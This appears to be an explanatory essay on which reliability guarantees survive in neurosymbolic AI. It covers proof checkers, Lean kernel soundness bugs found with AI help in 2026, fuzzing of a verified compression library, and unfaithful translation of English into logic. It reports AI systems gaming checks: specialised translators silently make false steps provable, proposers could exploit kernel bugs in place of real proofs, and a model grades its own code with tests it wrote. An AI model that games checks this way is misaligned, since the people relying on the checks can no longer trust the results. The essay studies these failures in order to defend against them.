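# Which reliability guarantees survive when symbolic systems are combined with neural networks

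## Formal guarantees and the assumptions they rest on

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbolic components such as logical rules, programs, solvers and proof checkers, so that both contribute to the result. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, suggests that the idea arguably goes back to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts published a logical calculus of nervous activity. A prominent recent example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, in which a neural network proposes proof steps and Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, checks them.

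Much of the interest in neurosymbolic systems comes from the hope that they will be more reliable than neural networks alone. A network that did well on its test examples may still fail on the next input, and its behaviour is hard to prove anything about. Classical symbolic systems offer stronger guarantees. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is valid; if a planner returns a plan, the plan reaches its goal in the planner's model; if a message passes validation, it has the agreed form. Each guarantee holds only when its condition is met, and in a neurosymbolic system that often depends on the network.

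### Model, specification and environment

A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a system has a given property if certain assumptions hold. The property is expressed as a formal specification, usually written φ, in a language with exact semantics, so whether a system meets it has a definite answer. The proof uses a mathematical model of the system, M. The notation M ⊨ φ means that M satisfies φ.

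A model M of the controller for a three-floor lift might record the floor, whether the door is open and whether the cabin is moving, giving twelve possible combinations. Suppose the property φ requires that the door is never open while the cabin moves. Verification must then show that the controller can never reach the three combinations that φ forbids. A model checker does this by working through the possible executions of M. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains that the result covers every execution of the model, whereas testing covers only the runs that were tried. The other classical method is to describe the system by a formula and prove deductively that the formula implies φ.

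Verifying a controller also requires a model of its surroundings. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to a verification tool: a model of the system, a model of its environment E, and the property. The tool returns yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, an execution that ends in a violation. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) points out that writing E down makes the assumptions about the surroundings explicit; for a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. For the lift, E includes the motion sensor, and the proof assumes that the sensor reads "still" only when the cabin is still. If the sensor sticks, the door may open between floors. The proof still contains no error, because it covers only lifts with working sensors.

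Engineers had trouble with these inputs long before they added neural networks. *Sciduction* (2012) notes that specifications are rarely complete and sometimes inconsistent, that people usually write the environment model by hand, and that an incorrect environment model causes verification to miss bugs. Learned components make every input harder to supply. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list the variables that the environment model E should contain for a car in rush-hour traffic. They also ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and they observe that a system that keeps learning changes after the proof.

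They advise specifying the whole vehicle instead of the network, by requiring that it keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This requirement is easy to write down, but the car can only check the distance through its sensors, so the difficulty of recognising objects moves from the specification φ into the assumptions.

### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A procedure is sound if everything it accepts or derives is correct relative to its specification, and complete if it accepts or finds everything that is correct relative to that specification. A checker for lift controllers could be sound but useless because it rejects every controller, or complete but dangerous because it accepts every controller, including unsafe ones. A sound planner returns only plans that reach the goal in its model, and a complete planner finds a plan whenever the model allows one.

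Engineers often give up some completeness to keep soundness. One common way is to use an environment model that includes more behaviour than can occur. If the tool verifies a system against this model, the result also holds in the real environment, but some of the failures it reports are false alarms. This approach worked well for device drivers and memory protocols. For traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice.

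Neither property covers the machinery that does the checking. A guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is the software, hardware and definitions that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. A well-documented case is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system). The paper *seL4* reports a machine-checked proof that the C code conforms to an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, on supported architectures an automatic tool now verifies the output of the compiler and linker, so users need not trust either. Faults may remain in handwritten assembly, boot code and cache handling, which people review manually.

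A study of three formally verified distributed systems (programs that keep data consistent across several machines) gives some evidence that the remaining assumptions matter in practice. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes its main finding that more than eight months of searching turned up no bugs in the verified protocols. The search did turn up bugs in the specification, in the shim layer that connects verified code to everything else, and in auxiliary tools. The proofs held for what they covered, and the bugs were at the edge of that coverage, where a neural network added to a verified system usually sits.

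### What classical systems settle by construction

The guarantees of classical systems depend on three properties that their designers fix in advance. The most familiar is formal specification. For example, "the door is open and the cabin is moving" is unambiguously true or false in every state of the model.

Grounding in state is easier to overlook. In a program, the symbol `moving` names a variable whose value is whatever the memory holds. A classical planner uses a domain model, a symbolic description of the possible states and actions that sets out what each action requires and changes. A state in this model is a list of the facts that are true, so the symbols and the state cannot disagree within the model.

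Standard interfaces fix what components may exchange, or at least its format. An interface contract also records what a component requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. When one of the components is a neural network, the contract has to record much more. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that, in software that controls physical machines, a label such as "pedestrian" should come with the evidence behind it, the place and time for which it is valid, an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which the detector is reliable. They add that recording all this does not guarantee anything by itself.

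All three properties concern symbols inside a machine. Symbol grounding is the link between a symbol and what it is meant to denote, such as an object in an image or a fact about the current state. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) is the classic statement of the problem. Harnad defines a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes, although an outside reader can systematically interpret the whole. He compares this to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown characters and never to a meaning. Whatever the symbols mean is, in Harnad's words, "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

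Harnad proposed a hybrid remedy in which a neural network would learn the features that reliably separate categories in sensory input, such as horses, mules and donkeys. Elementary symbols would name these categories, and longer descriptions would build on those names. Harnad wanted a theory of mind, and asked whether symbols could have meaning of their own. A guarantee requires only that `moving` is true in the machine exactly when the cabin moves. An engineer can examine a simple sensor and vouch for that link, but with a learned network the link becomes a statistical regularity, which may hold for most inputs and fail for others. Developers of language models also often use "grounding" more loosely, to mean that a model retrieves documents or cites sources. Mättas, Järv and Tammet warn in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* that this alone implies neither grounding in the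 classical sense nor any guarantee of correctness.

### Ways of joining neural and symbolic parts

Mättas and colleagues distinguish nine ways of combining symbolic and neural components, extending an earlier list of six by Henry Kautz. d'Avila Garcez makes a broader distinction between integration, which builds logic into a network's architecture or training objective, and hybrid systems, in which separate components communicate. For guarantees, it is more useful to classify systems by which part of the classical argument the network takes over. Most systems then fall into one of four arrangements.

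A neural proposer can work with a symbolic checker, as in AlphaProof. Zheng and colleagues describe the general workflow as "propose, verify, refine." A model generates a candidate program or proof, an independent tool checks it, and any counterexample or failed proof step goes back to the model for another attempt. The network handles only the search, and soundness doesn't depend on the search, so the network can stay outside the trusted base however unreliable it is, provided the checker is small and free of bugs. But completeness is no longer guaranteed, because the network may never find a proof that exists.

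A language model can translate an English requirement into a formula φ, from which a solver then reasons soundly. The classical proof took φ as given, but here the network writes it. Suppose the requirement is that the lift door may open only when the cabin is at a floor, and the model writes "if the door is open, the cabin is level with a floor". A cabin that passes the second floor at full speed with its door open satisfies this formula at that moment, so the formula is not a faithful formalisation, a formal statement that means the same as the English requirement. The solver cannot detect the fault, because the English sentence has no exact semantics to compare the formula with.

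A symbolic reasoner can get its symbols from a neural network called a concept extractor, which grounds them by mapping raw input, such as an image, to symbols. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives a general form for many such systems, consisting of a logic and a belief function that gives a weight to each possible assignment of values to the symbols. Inference sums these weights over the assignments that the logic selects, or integrates them if the values are continuous.

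In their example, a camera monitors a mathematics department, and the rule is that happiness requires coffee or a publication. Suppose the network estimates probabilities of 0.9 for happiness, 0.2 for coffee and 0.1 for a publication, and the three are treated as independent. Of the eight possible assignments, only happiness with neither coffee nor a publication breaks the rule. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so the rule holds with probability 0.352. This calculation is exact for the given estimates even if the estimates themselves are wrong, for example because the network mistook tea for coffee.

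Zheng and colleagues note that a faulty step from perception to symbols can satisfy the syntax of an interface and still invalidate the reasoning that follows. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) treats a neural component as an encoder, a network and a decoder that returns a message, such as a field read from a passport picture. It argues that verified properties of the network do not establish that the message is reliable. Training may even reward wrong meanings that happen to yield correct final answers, which the literature calls reasoning shortcuts.

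The remaining arrangement places a network under logical constraints, either through a penalty during training or through a layer that restricts its outputs. The network replaces a program whose steps an engineer could have checked against the specification. With a penalty, we have to assume that the network generalises well enough to obey the constraints on new inputs. With a restricting layer, every output obeys the constraints as written but may still be wrong. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A network receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events and should return the probability of both, which is 0.14. Forcing its output to lie between 0 and 1 ensures that the output is a valid probability, but not that it equals 0.14.

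Some researchers instead extract rules from a trained network. d'Avila Garcez gives the example of a learned relation "greater than". Once the relation is expressed as a logical rule, reasoning with it is correct for any number of objects, far beyond the training data. But the rules only approximate the network, with a mismatch called fidelity error, so a proof about the rules does not necessarily hold for the network itself.

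### Encouraging compliance and enforcing it

These arrangements differ in how firmly a requirement binds the network. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places AI systems along four dimensions: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The assurance dimension runs from weak to strong. The weakest level covers networks that developers trained without any stated requirement and must validate from outside. The middle range covers requirements that act as soft or hard constraints, often after developers translate the logic into a differentiable form that training can use. It also includes output layers that give forbidden outputs zero probability. The next level covers checks on a finished network or its results. The strongest level covers networks "verified by design", whose architecture has the requirement built in.

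A network that predicts missing links in a database of facts sits low on the scale because it offers only soft assurances, though its developers can strengthen them by deleting predictions that break the database's type rules. AlphaProof ranks high because Lean checks its proofs. Even the strongest guarantees are conditional. Some physics networks conserve energy by construction, and Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that such assurances depend on the assumed structure being correct. A network built this way would always predict, wrongly, that a machine with friction loses no energy. Chiatti and colleagues call their treatment only qualitative and leave the metrics to later work.

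Marra and colleagues distinguish more sharply between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and training penalties encourage compliance, but they allow trade-offs and guarantee nothing about future inputs. A separate decision layer can enforce compliance by checking each output against a formal specification and repairing or rejecting those that violate it. Their main example is shields, runtime components that block actions which could violate a safety specification. This distinction splits the RAIL scale in the middle, and soft constraints count as encouragement even though they use logic. Mättas and colleagues reach a similar view from the survey literature and warn against conflating mitigation with guarantees. When a paper reports measurements but no formal result, they describe the system as "bounded or hardened".

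Enforcement guarantees only that a system meets its specification. Marra and colleagues add that the result matches what the user intended only if the specification captures that intention and the model's computations respect the meaning of the symbols. In their account, researchers still need to work out when guarantees for single components extend to a complete system. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and similar machines, likewise finds that it is hard to connect neural perception and symbolic reasoning with the behaviour of the whole system using existing verification techniques.

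Before accepting a formal claim, Mättas and colleagues ask what it specifies, what it models, which components it covers and what limits the method has. The questions for a neurosymbolic design are slightly different. They ask which property the mechanism preserves, relative to which specification and model, and who or what supplies the assumption. If a camera and a neural network replace the lift's motion sensor, the controller, the specification and the proof stay the same. The door will still never open while the network reports motion, but whether it can open while the cabin is moving now depends on the network.

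## Proof checkers applied to machine-generated proofs and programs

A proof checker's verdict does not depend on the reliability of the network that proposes the proofs. For example, suppose a network outputs 83 × 97 as evidence that 8,051 is not prime. Anyone can multiply the two numbers, get 8,051 and accept the claim, without knowing how the network produced the factors. If the network had output 81 × 99, the product would have been 8,019 and the claim would have remained unproved.

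### Why the network can stay outside the trusted base

Lean allows the same kind of check for any theorem that people can state formally. A theorem's statement is a type in Lean, and a proof is an expression of that type, much as `3 + 4` is an expression of type integer. The full expression can be enormous, so people and networks usually write short commands called tactics, which Lean's front end expands into the expression. The kernel, a comparatively small program, then works out the expression's type by fixed rules and compares it with the theorem's statement. If the kernel is correct, a faulty tactic or a badly trained network can at worst produce an expression that the kernel rejects. AlphaProof's training also rewarded the network for proofs that Lean accepted.

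*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) proposes that systems for constraint problems such as Sudoku and scheduling should never show users an output that hasn't passed a symbolic check. A network proposes an answer, and a checker tests it against the problem's constraints. If the answer fails, the checker returns a specific diagnosis, such as two 5s in row 3, and the network tries again. After a fixed number of failures, a conventional solver takes over.

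The procedure returns an answer y only if the checker has passed it or a sound solver has produced it. The user therefore receives either an answer that satisfies C or a proof that no solution exists. This argument makes no assumption about the network, so it holds even for one that guesses at random.

This rule is stricter than giving a language model access to a checker. Kong and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kambhampati and colleagues, describe models that answer without calling the tool and models that call it but discard a correct result. In both cases, unchecked answers reach the user even if the checker is sound, so the guarantee also depends on how engineers connect the model and the checker.

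The largest proof produced this way is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents running Claude, the company's language model, wrote a complete Lean version in eleven days in August 2026. The Lean proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

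Nobody is going to read all 13 million lines of the proof described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, so confidence in the result depends on how the team checked it. The agents worked on a platform that split the proof into 29,511 theorems and compiled each one separately, assuming that the statements it depended on were true. This method can miss circular reasoning, because two theorems that each depend on the other would both compile. On the evening the last piece was proved, a Claude agent told the team that the result was provisional until a recheck had ruled out circular dependencies, among other things.

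The team recompiled every theorem the next morning and built the whole proof as a single Lean project the day after. That build fails if any step contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The team then ran two outside tools. Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, confirmed that the proved theorem exactly matched the one in a short reference file, and replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separate implementation of the kernel in Rust, also accepted every declaration. None of these checks depended on how Claude had found the proof.

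### What a failed search leaves open

If the network had found no factors of 8,051, the number might have been prime, or the search might have been poor. A proof checker leaves the same uncertainty when the network finds no proof, because it can only check the proofs it receives.

In its best-known result, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, but found no solution to the two in combinatorics. Both of those problems have solutions, so the failure was due to AlphaProof's search and was not evidence that no proof exists.

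Claude's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem also failed, even though the theorem had been known to be true for three decades. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The later attempt succeeded after the team moved to a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which, so the agents could see what to prove next.

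Benchmark results give a rough idea of how much a prover's success depends on its search. Kong and colleagues cite two systems tested on miniF2F, a set of competition problems stated in formal language. Kimina-Prover solved about 53% of the problems in its best single-pass result, while BFS-Prover-V2, which used Lean to check each step of a longer search, solved 95.08%. At least 42% of the problems therefore had proofs that Kimina-Prover missed, and the remaining 5% may have proofs that neither system found.

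The fallback solver restores completeness for Sudoku. Kong and colleagues use the example of AKOrN, a neural solver that gets 89.5% of puzzles right when they have fewer clues than its training puzzles. A checker identifies the other 10.5% and a conventional solver finishes them, so the combined system solves every puzzle. This works because a Sudoku grid has finitely many fillings and good solvers search them quickly.

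General mathematics has no such fallback. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually find a proof if one existed, but would otherwise run forever. Even for theorems of modest size, the list would be far too long to be useful. A theorem prover built on this design therefore keeps only half of the Sudoku guarantee, because every proof it returns is valid but it may return nothing. To show that a conjecture is false, someone has to supply a counterexample or a proof of its negation, and the same kernel can check either.

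### Neural judges in place of symbolic checkers

Formalising a proof can take a lot of computation, even when the mathematics is already known. Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion output tokens. A network that could reliably check ordinary proofs would avoid this work. Kong and colleagues consider the objection that an explicit symbolic verifier may be unnecessary if a language model judges proofs well enough.

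They reply by distinguishing two uses of language models that the objection conflates. If a model translates an informal proof into Lean and the kernel checks it, the checker is still symbolic and remains sound, though the translation may state the wrong theorem. If the model itself judges the proof, soundness becomes probabilistic. Kong and colleagues say that even strong learned verifiers accept wrong answers too often to meet their threshold, a violation rate below 1%. They add that a model checking its own work applies the same heuristics that produced the mistake.

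The argument from error rates may not last, since judges are improving and the 1% threshold is a choice. A more durable problem is that a search can submit any number of attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one flawed proof in 200, and its errors are independent. If a network submits 200 flawed proofs, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Training the network on the judge's verdicts would probably raise that chance, because it would reward flawed proofs that the judge passes. With a sound checker, the chance is zero however many proofs the network submits.

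In the Fermat project, agents acting as neural judges usually reviewed whether a statement was true before other agents tried to prove it. Anthropic says that this caught several false statements early. The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, Claude admitted passing a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it. That evening it found that it had passed another after wrongly cancelling a multiplication from both sides of an equation. On a clock, for example, doubling one o'clock and doubling seven o'clock both give two o'clock, so the doubling can't be cancelled.

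Other agents found both errors. If they had missed them, the project would have lost time trying to prove something false, but its soundness did not depend on their review. Fallible reviewers can therefore help choose what to attempt, as long as something else decides which results to accept.

Kong and colleagues include code generation among the fields where their design already works, with unit tests as the checker. In the study they cite, GPT-4 tested its own programs and raised its success rate on a coding benchmark from 80% to 91%. They list the 91% as a "certified rate". However, GPT-4 chose the test inputs itself, and a program that passes may still fail on other inputs, so it has no certificate by their own definition.

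### The kernel bugs of 2026

All of this assumes the kernel is correct. Soundness bugs in Lean used to be rare. *Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents a second Lean checker written in Lean, explains that they generally occur where developers tested too little because they had not considered the possible error. AI models have proved good at finding such places. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, Lean's developers published four releases that fixed soundness bugs in the kernel or in the software it runs on.

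A soundness bug in Lean's proof-checking kernel lets someone prove `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so one bug can yield a "proof" of any theorem. Proofs that don't rely on the bug remain valid, but the kernel's acceptance no longer distinguishes them from those that do.

Patrick Hulin found the first of the summer's bugs with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was relatively harmless. The exploit needed a program embedded in a Lean file that ran in the same process as the kernel while Lean processed the file. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), malicious programs in that position already had more direct ways to get bad proofs accepted. People who used comparator, the recommended tool for proofs from untrusted sources, were safe.

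The bug fixed on 28 July was more serious, because comparator gave no protection against it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the Lean developers' account at length. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that contained no gaps and passed the kernel. The conjecture, unsolved for nearly a century, says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour.

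Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. The front end checked that part, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. However, a program could bypass the front end and send a definition straight to the kernel. The developers describe this as an error in the implementation, not in the logical theory behind Lean.

More followed in August, when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three further routes to a proof of `False`, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean's release notes for version 4.34 (2026) describe them:

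- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could change its answer to a later one. Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on the order of the questions.
- A test for whether an expression was a proposition returned "no" in some cases where the kernel should have rejected the expression altogether.
- A counter that Lean's runtime uses to manage memory could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a false proof.

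The first two were errors in how the kernel checks proofs. The third was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses and that even a small kernel depends on. Version 4.34 also requires a newer release of GMP, an external library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older releases could make Lean accept incorrect results. Other changes guard against errors that nobody has found yet. For example, the kernel now checks the rules that it generates itself instead of accepting them unchecked.

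Users can enlarge the trusted base without meaning to. Lean has an option to run compiled code and treat the result as proved, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a low-level text function whose compiled version and logical definition disagreed in an extreme case, where one returned an empty string and the other a full one. The security company derived a contradiction from the two answers and used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, which Lean marked as successful in the usual way. The kernel was not at fault. Lean's list of the axioms behind the proof included an extra one for the compiled code, so the proof would have failed in the build that Anthropic used for its own proof, which allows only the three standard axioms.

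Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz episode, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Lean's developers stress that the three August exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from an untrusted source and not for people who compile only their own code. A neural proposer is an untrusted source by design. For a search that receives only a pass or a fail, exploiting a kernel bug works as well as finding a real proof. The proposer-checker argument therefore requires a kernel that withstands deliberate attack, not just one that works on proofs written in good faith.

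### How far independent checkers help

The usual remedy is to check important proofs with more than one kernel. Slides from June by Lean's developers (2026) gave the rationale that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The summer's bugs tested this rationale.

| Fault | Separate checkers that avoided it | Separate checkers that did not |
|---|---|---|
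| Missing check in type definitions (28 July) | Current nanoda | Lean4lean; week-old nanoda accepted the Collatz file through a different bug |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | Nanoda; lean-inductive-models | None reported |
| Faulty test for propositions | Lean4lean, as far as the developers know | Nanoda |
| Overflowing memory counter | Nanoda and others that do not use Lean's runtime | None reported |

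Independent checkers helped in every row, but no single one was enough. Lean4lean missed the July bug because its code for handling type definitions is translated from the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean is not really an independent implementation. Nanoda is much more independent of the official kernel, but it had the same faulty test for propositions. The two agreed on that bogus proof, so comparing their results would not have exposed the error.

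The Collatz file passed both the official kernel and a version of nanoda that was a week out of date, although the two had unrelated bugs. The official kernel never checked a certain expression, while the old nanoda checked it but wrongly accepted its form. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before the Lean bug came to light. According to skybrian's extracts, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

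A second checker adds less protection against deliberate attacks than against accidental errors. If two checkers each missed one bad proof in a thousand, and their failures were independent, both would miss only one in a million. That calculation works for accidental errors, but someone who searches for bugs can exploit one from each checker in a single file. The chance of a bad proof passing both then depends on how hard such bugs are to find. Requiring two checkers is still an obstacle, and the Lean developers conclude that checking with an independent kernel still works. They add that users need current versions of both.

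More checkers are now available. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, compared 36 of them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean accepted none, though lean4lean failed to accept seven of the valid proofs, which is a loss of completeness, not soundness. Rejecting every invalid proof in the test does not prove that a checker is sound, because the test includes only invalid proofs that someone has already thought of.

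The team recompiled the Fermat proof on 18 August, three days before Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) announced fixes for the bugs that OpenAI had reported. The kernel they used must therefore have contained those bugs. This is weak grounds for doubting the theorem, since the exploits needed carefully constructed input and the proof follows a published argument. It does show that the reliability of a checked proof depends on the version of the checker.

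A formal proof can be rechecked whenever a kernel is repaired. A full build of the Fermat proof takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores. Keeping the source up to date takes more work. By Claude's own account, moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files.

### A verified program under attack

Proof checkers can also cover software, but the guarantee must still hold when a mathematical definition becomes a running program. For example, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. This rules out data loss within the size limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the output is smaller, since a "compressor" that changed nothing would also satisfy the theorem.

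kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports an attempt to break the program in spring 2026. The method was fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs in the hope of making it fail. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the work would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. He also removed an optional link to the original C library, leaving only the code written in Lean.

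Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They covered six parts of the program, including compression, decompression and the unpacking of several archive formats, and started from 359 sample files. Claude also used tools that detect memory errors while a program runs, searched the code for suspicious patterns, and wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib. The fuzzers executed the program 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it.

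They found no memory errors in the verified code. One of the two bugs behind the crashes was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the size calculation wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved only a few bytes and tried to read far more data into them. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and any program that let a user control the size of a request could be vulnerable.

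The other bug was in lean-zip itself, in the parser that reads the headers of ZIP archives. The agents who built lean-zip had proved nothing about this parser. The header of a 156-byte file could list a size of several exabytes, and the parser would request that much memory without comparing the number with the actual size of the file. The program then crashed, so an attacker could use such a file to deny service to other users. The standard `unzip` tool handles these files without trouble.

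kirancodes.me compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, in which researchers found no bugs in the verified optimisation passes but did find some in the unverified front end. The study of verified distributed systems that Faria quotes, by Fonseca and colleagues, found the same pattern. The runtime bug is the more worrying of the two, because proving more theorems about lean-zip would not have removed it. Lean's official kernel depends on the same runtime, and four months later OpenAI's models used a different memory fault there to construct a false proof.

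The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but the proofs may not be the only reason for it. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents many of those errors in all programs, even unverified ones. In its assessment of the code, Claude credited Lean's type system. To measure what the proofs added, someone would have to run the same tests on an unverified Lean program that does the same job, and also check for wrong output.

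## Translating natural-language intent into formal specifications

A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line of Lean, which anyone can compare with a textbook. Most users start from less precise text, such as a comment in a program, a safety requirement or a refund policy, and want a language model to translate it into logic, a step called autoformalisation. If the model mistranslates the text, even a bug-free kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The same problem arises when a language model writes a planner's domain model.

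As the lift-door example showed, no checker can compare a formal statement with an informal intention. The meaning of an English sentence depends on conventions that its readers share and on what its author had in mind. Writing that meaning down in logic for a checker to use would only produce a second formalisation, which might also be wrong.

Symbolic tools can still prove that some translations are wrong, but they cannot prove that a translation is right. If a prover refutes the formal version of a theorem known to be true, the translation must be wrong.

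### Three versions of the extreme-value theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends. The faithful version assumes that K is a compact, non-empty set of real numbers and that f is continuous on K. It concludes:

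∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x)

In words, K has a point x where f is at least as high as it is anywhere else in K.

The English sentence doesn't say that the set is non-empty, but mathematicians assume it without noticing. A faithful formal translation has to add this condition, because the word-for-word version is false: the empty set is compact and has no point at which f could reach a maximum.

Another version keeps every assumption but swaps "there is" and "for all":

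∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K: f(y) ≤ f(x)

This means that for every point y there is some point x where f(x) is at least as large as f(y). It is always true because x can equal y, so it holds even for f(x) = x on the open interval from 0 to 1, where f has no maximum. A prover would prove it immediately, Lean would correctly accept the proof, and anyone counting proved theorems would count it as a success.

All three versions are well-formed Lean. Even the faithful one covers only sets of real numbers, which suits a calculus course but is too narrow for a topology textbook, where compact sets also occur in more general spaces. Whether a translation is faithful therefore depends on where the sentence came from.

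### Common errors and their symptoms

Dropping a hypothesis, such as "non-empty", makes a theorem claim too much. The result is often false, so the prover can't prove it and someone may investigate. Changing the order of quantifiers can make a theorem claim too little, in which case there is no failed proof to alert anyone to the error.

Verification also gives no warning when a specification's conclusion is weaker than intended. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is at least 0, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. For the list 5, 3, 7, that program returns 0 instead of 7 and still passes verification.

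A vacuous specification rules out no programs. Its requirement may be missing or true of every program. Its assumptions may also contradict each other, so they can never all hold and any requirement follows from them.

Silent correction happens when the original claim is false but its translation is true. This may be welcome if the author made a typo, but it defeats the purpose of a check meant to find mistakes. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the translation is also vacuous. A reasoning step that began from 3ˣ = 5 was altered to give 51 instead of the correct 45. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false conclusion became provable. When Kimina translated the unaltered step, it correctly declared x to be a real number.

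Translating business rules can introduce the same errors. Suppose a shop's policy says that customers may return shoes within 30 days, and a model translates this as "if at most 30 days have passed, a return is allowed". The shop meant that returns are allowed *only* within 30 days, but the formula doesn't rule out later returns. If a chatbot promises a refund on day 40, a solver will find no contradiction.

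### Measurements in mathematics

Measuring faithfulness usually requires expert translations to compare against. Cornish and colleagues instead needed to know only whether each input was true. They took 1,179 worked solutions that human annotators had found free of errors and split them into 12,784 reasoning steps. A language model then altered each step to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. A translation was wrong if the prover refuted it when the original step was true, or proved it when the step was false.

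This test depends on the altered steps being false. Three language models classified 97.8% of them as false, and human annotators agreed with one of these models on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

Four of the systems were small models trained specifically to translate into Lean, and all four often turned false steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, also silently corrected false ones most often on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this much less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because developers tune the specialised models to produce correct Lean proofs. Such training can encourage a model to make every statement provable.

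When they repeated the test with steps altered by simple text rules, Goedel's rate of proved false steps rose by a further 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. They interpret this as more silent correction, but part of the rise may have occurred because the rules sometimes left a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd".

The test gives a lower bound on the number of unfaithful translations because it misses any error that doesn't change whether the statement is true. For example, a system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

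Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, tested whether language models can find the errors in a translation when they can also read the surrounding text. For their benchmark, FaithAlign, four experts took 460 statements and linked each phrase to its counterpart in the Lean version. The experts included definitions that appear elsewhere in the source, and marked 750 of the 4,982 links as unfaithful. Eight models then attempted the same task.

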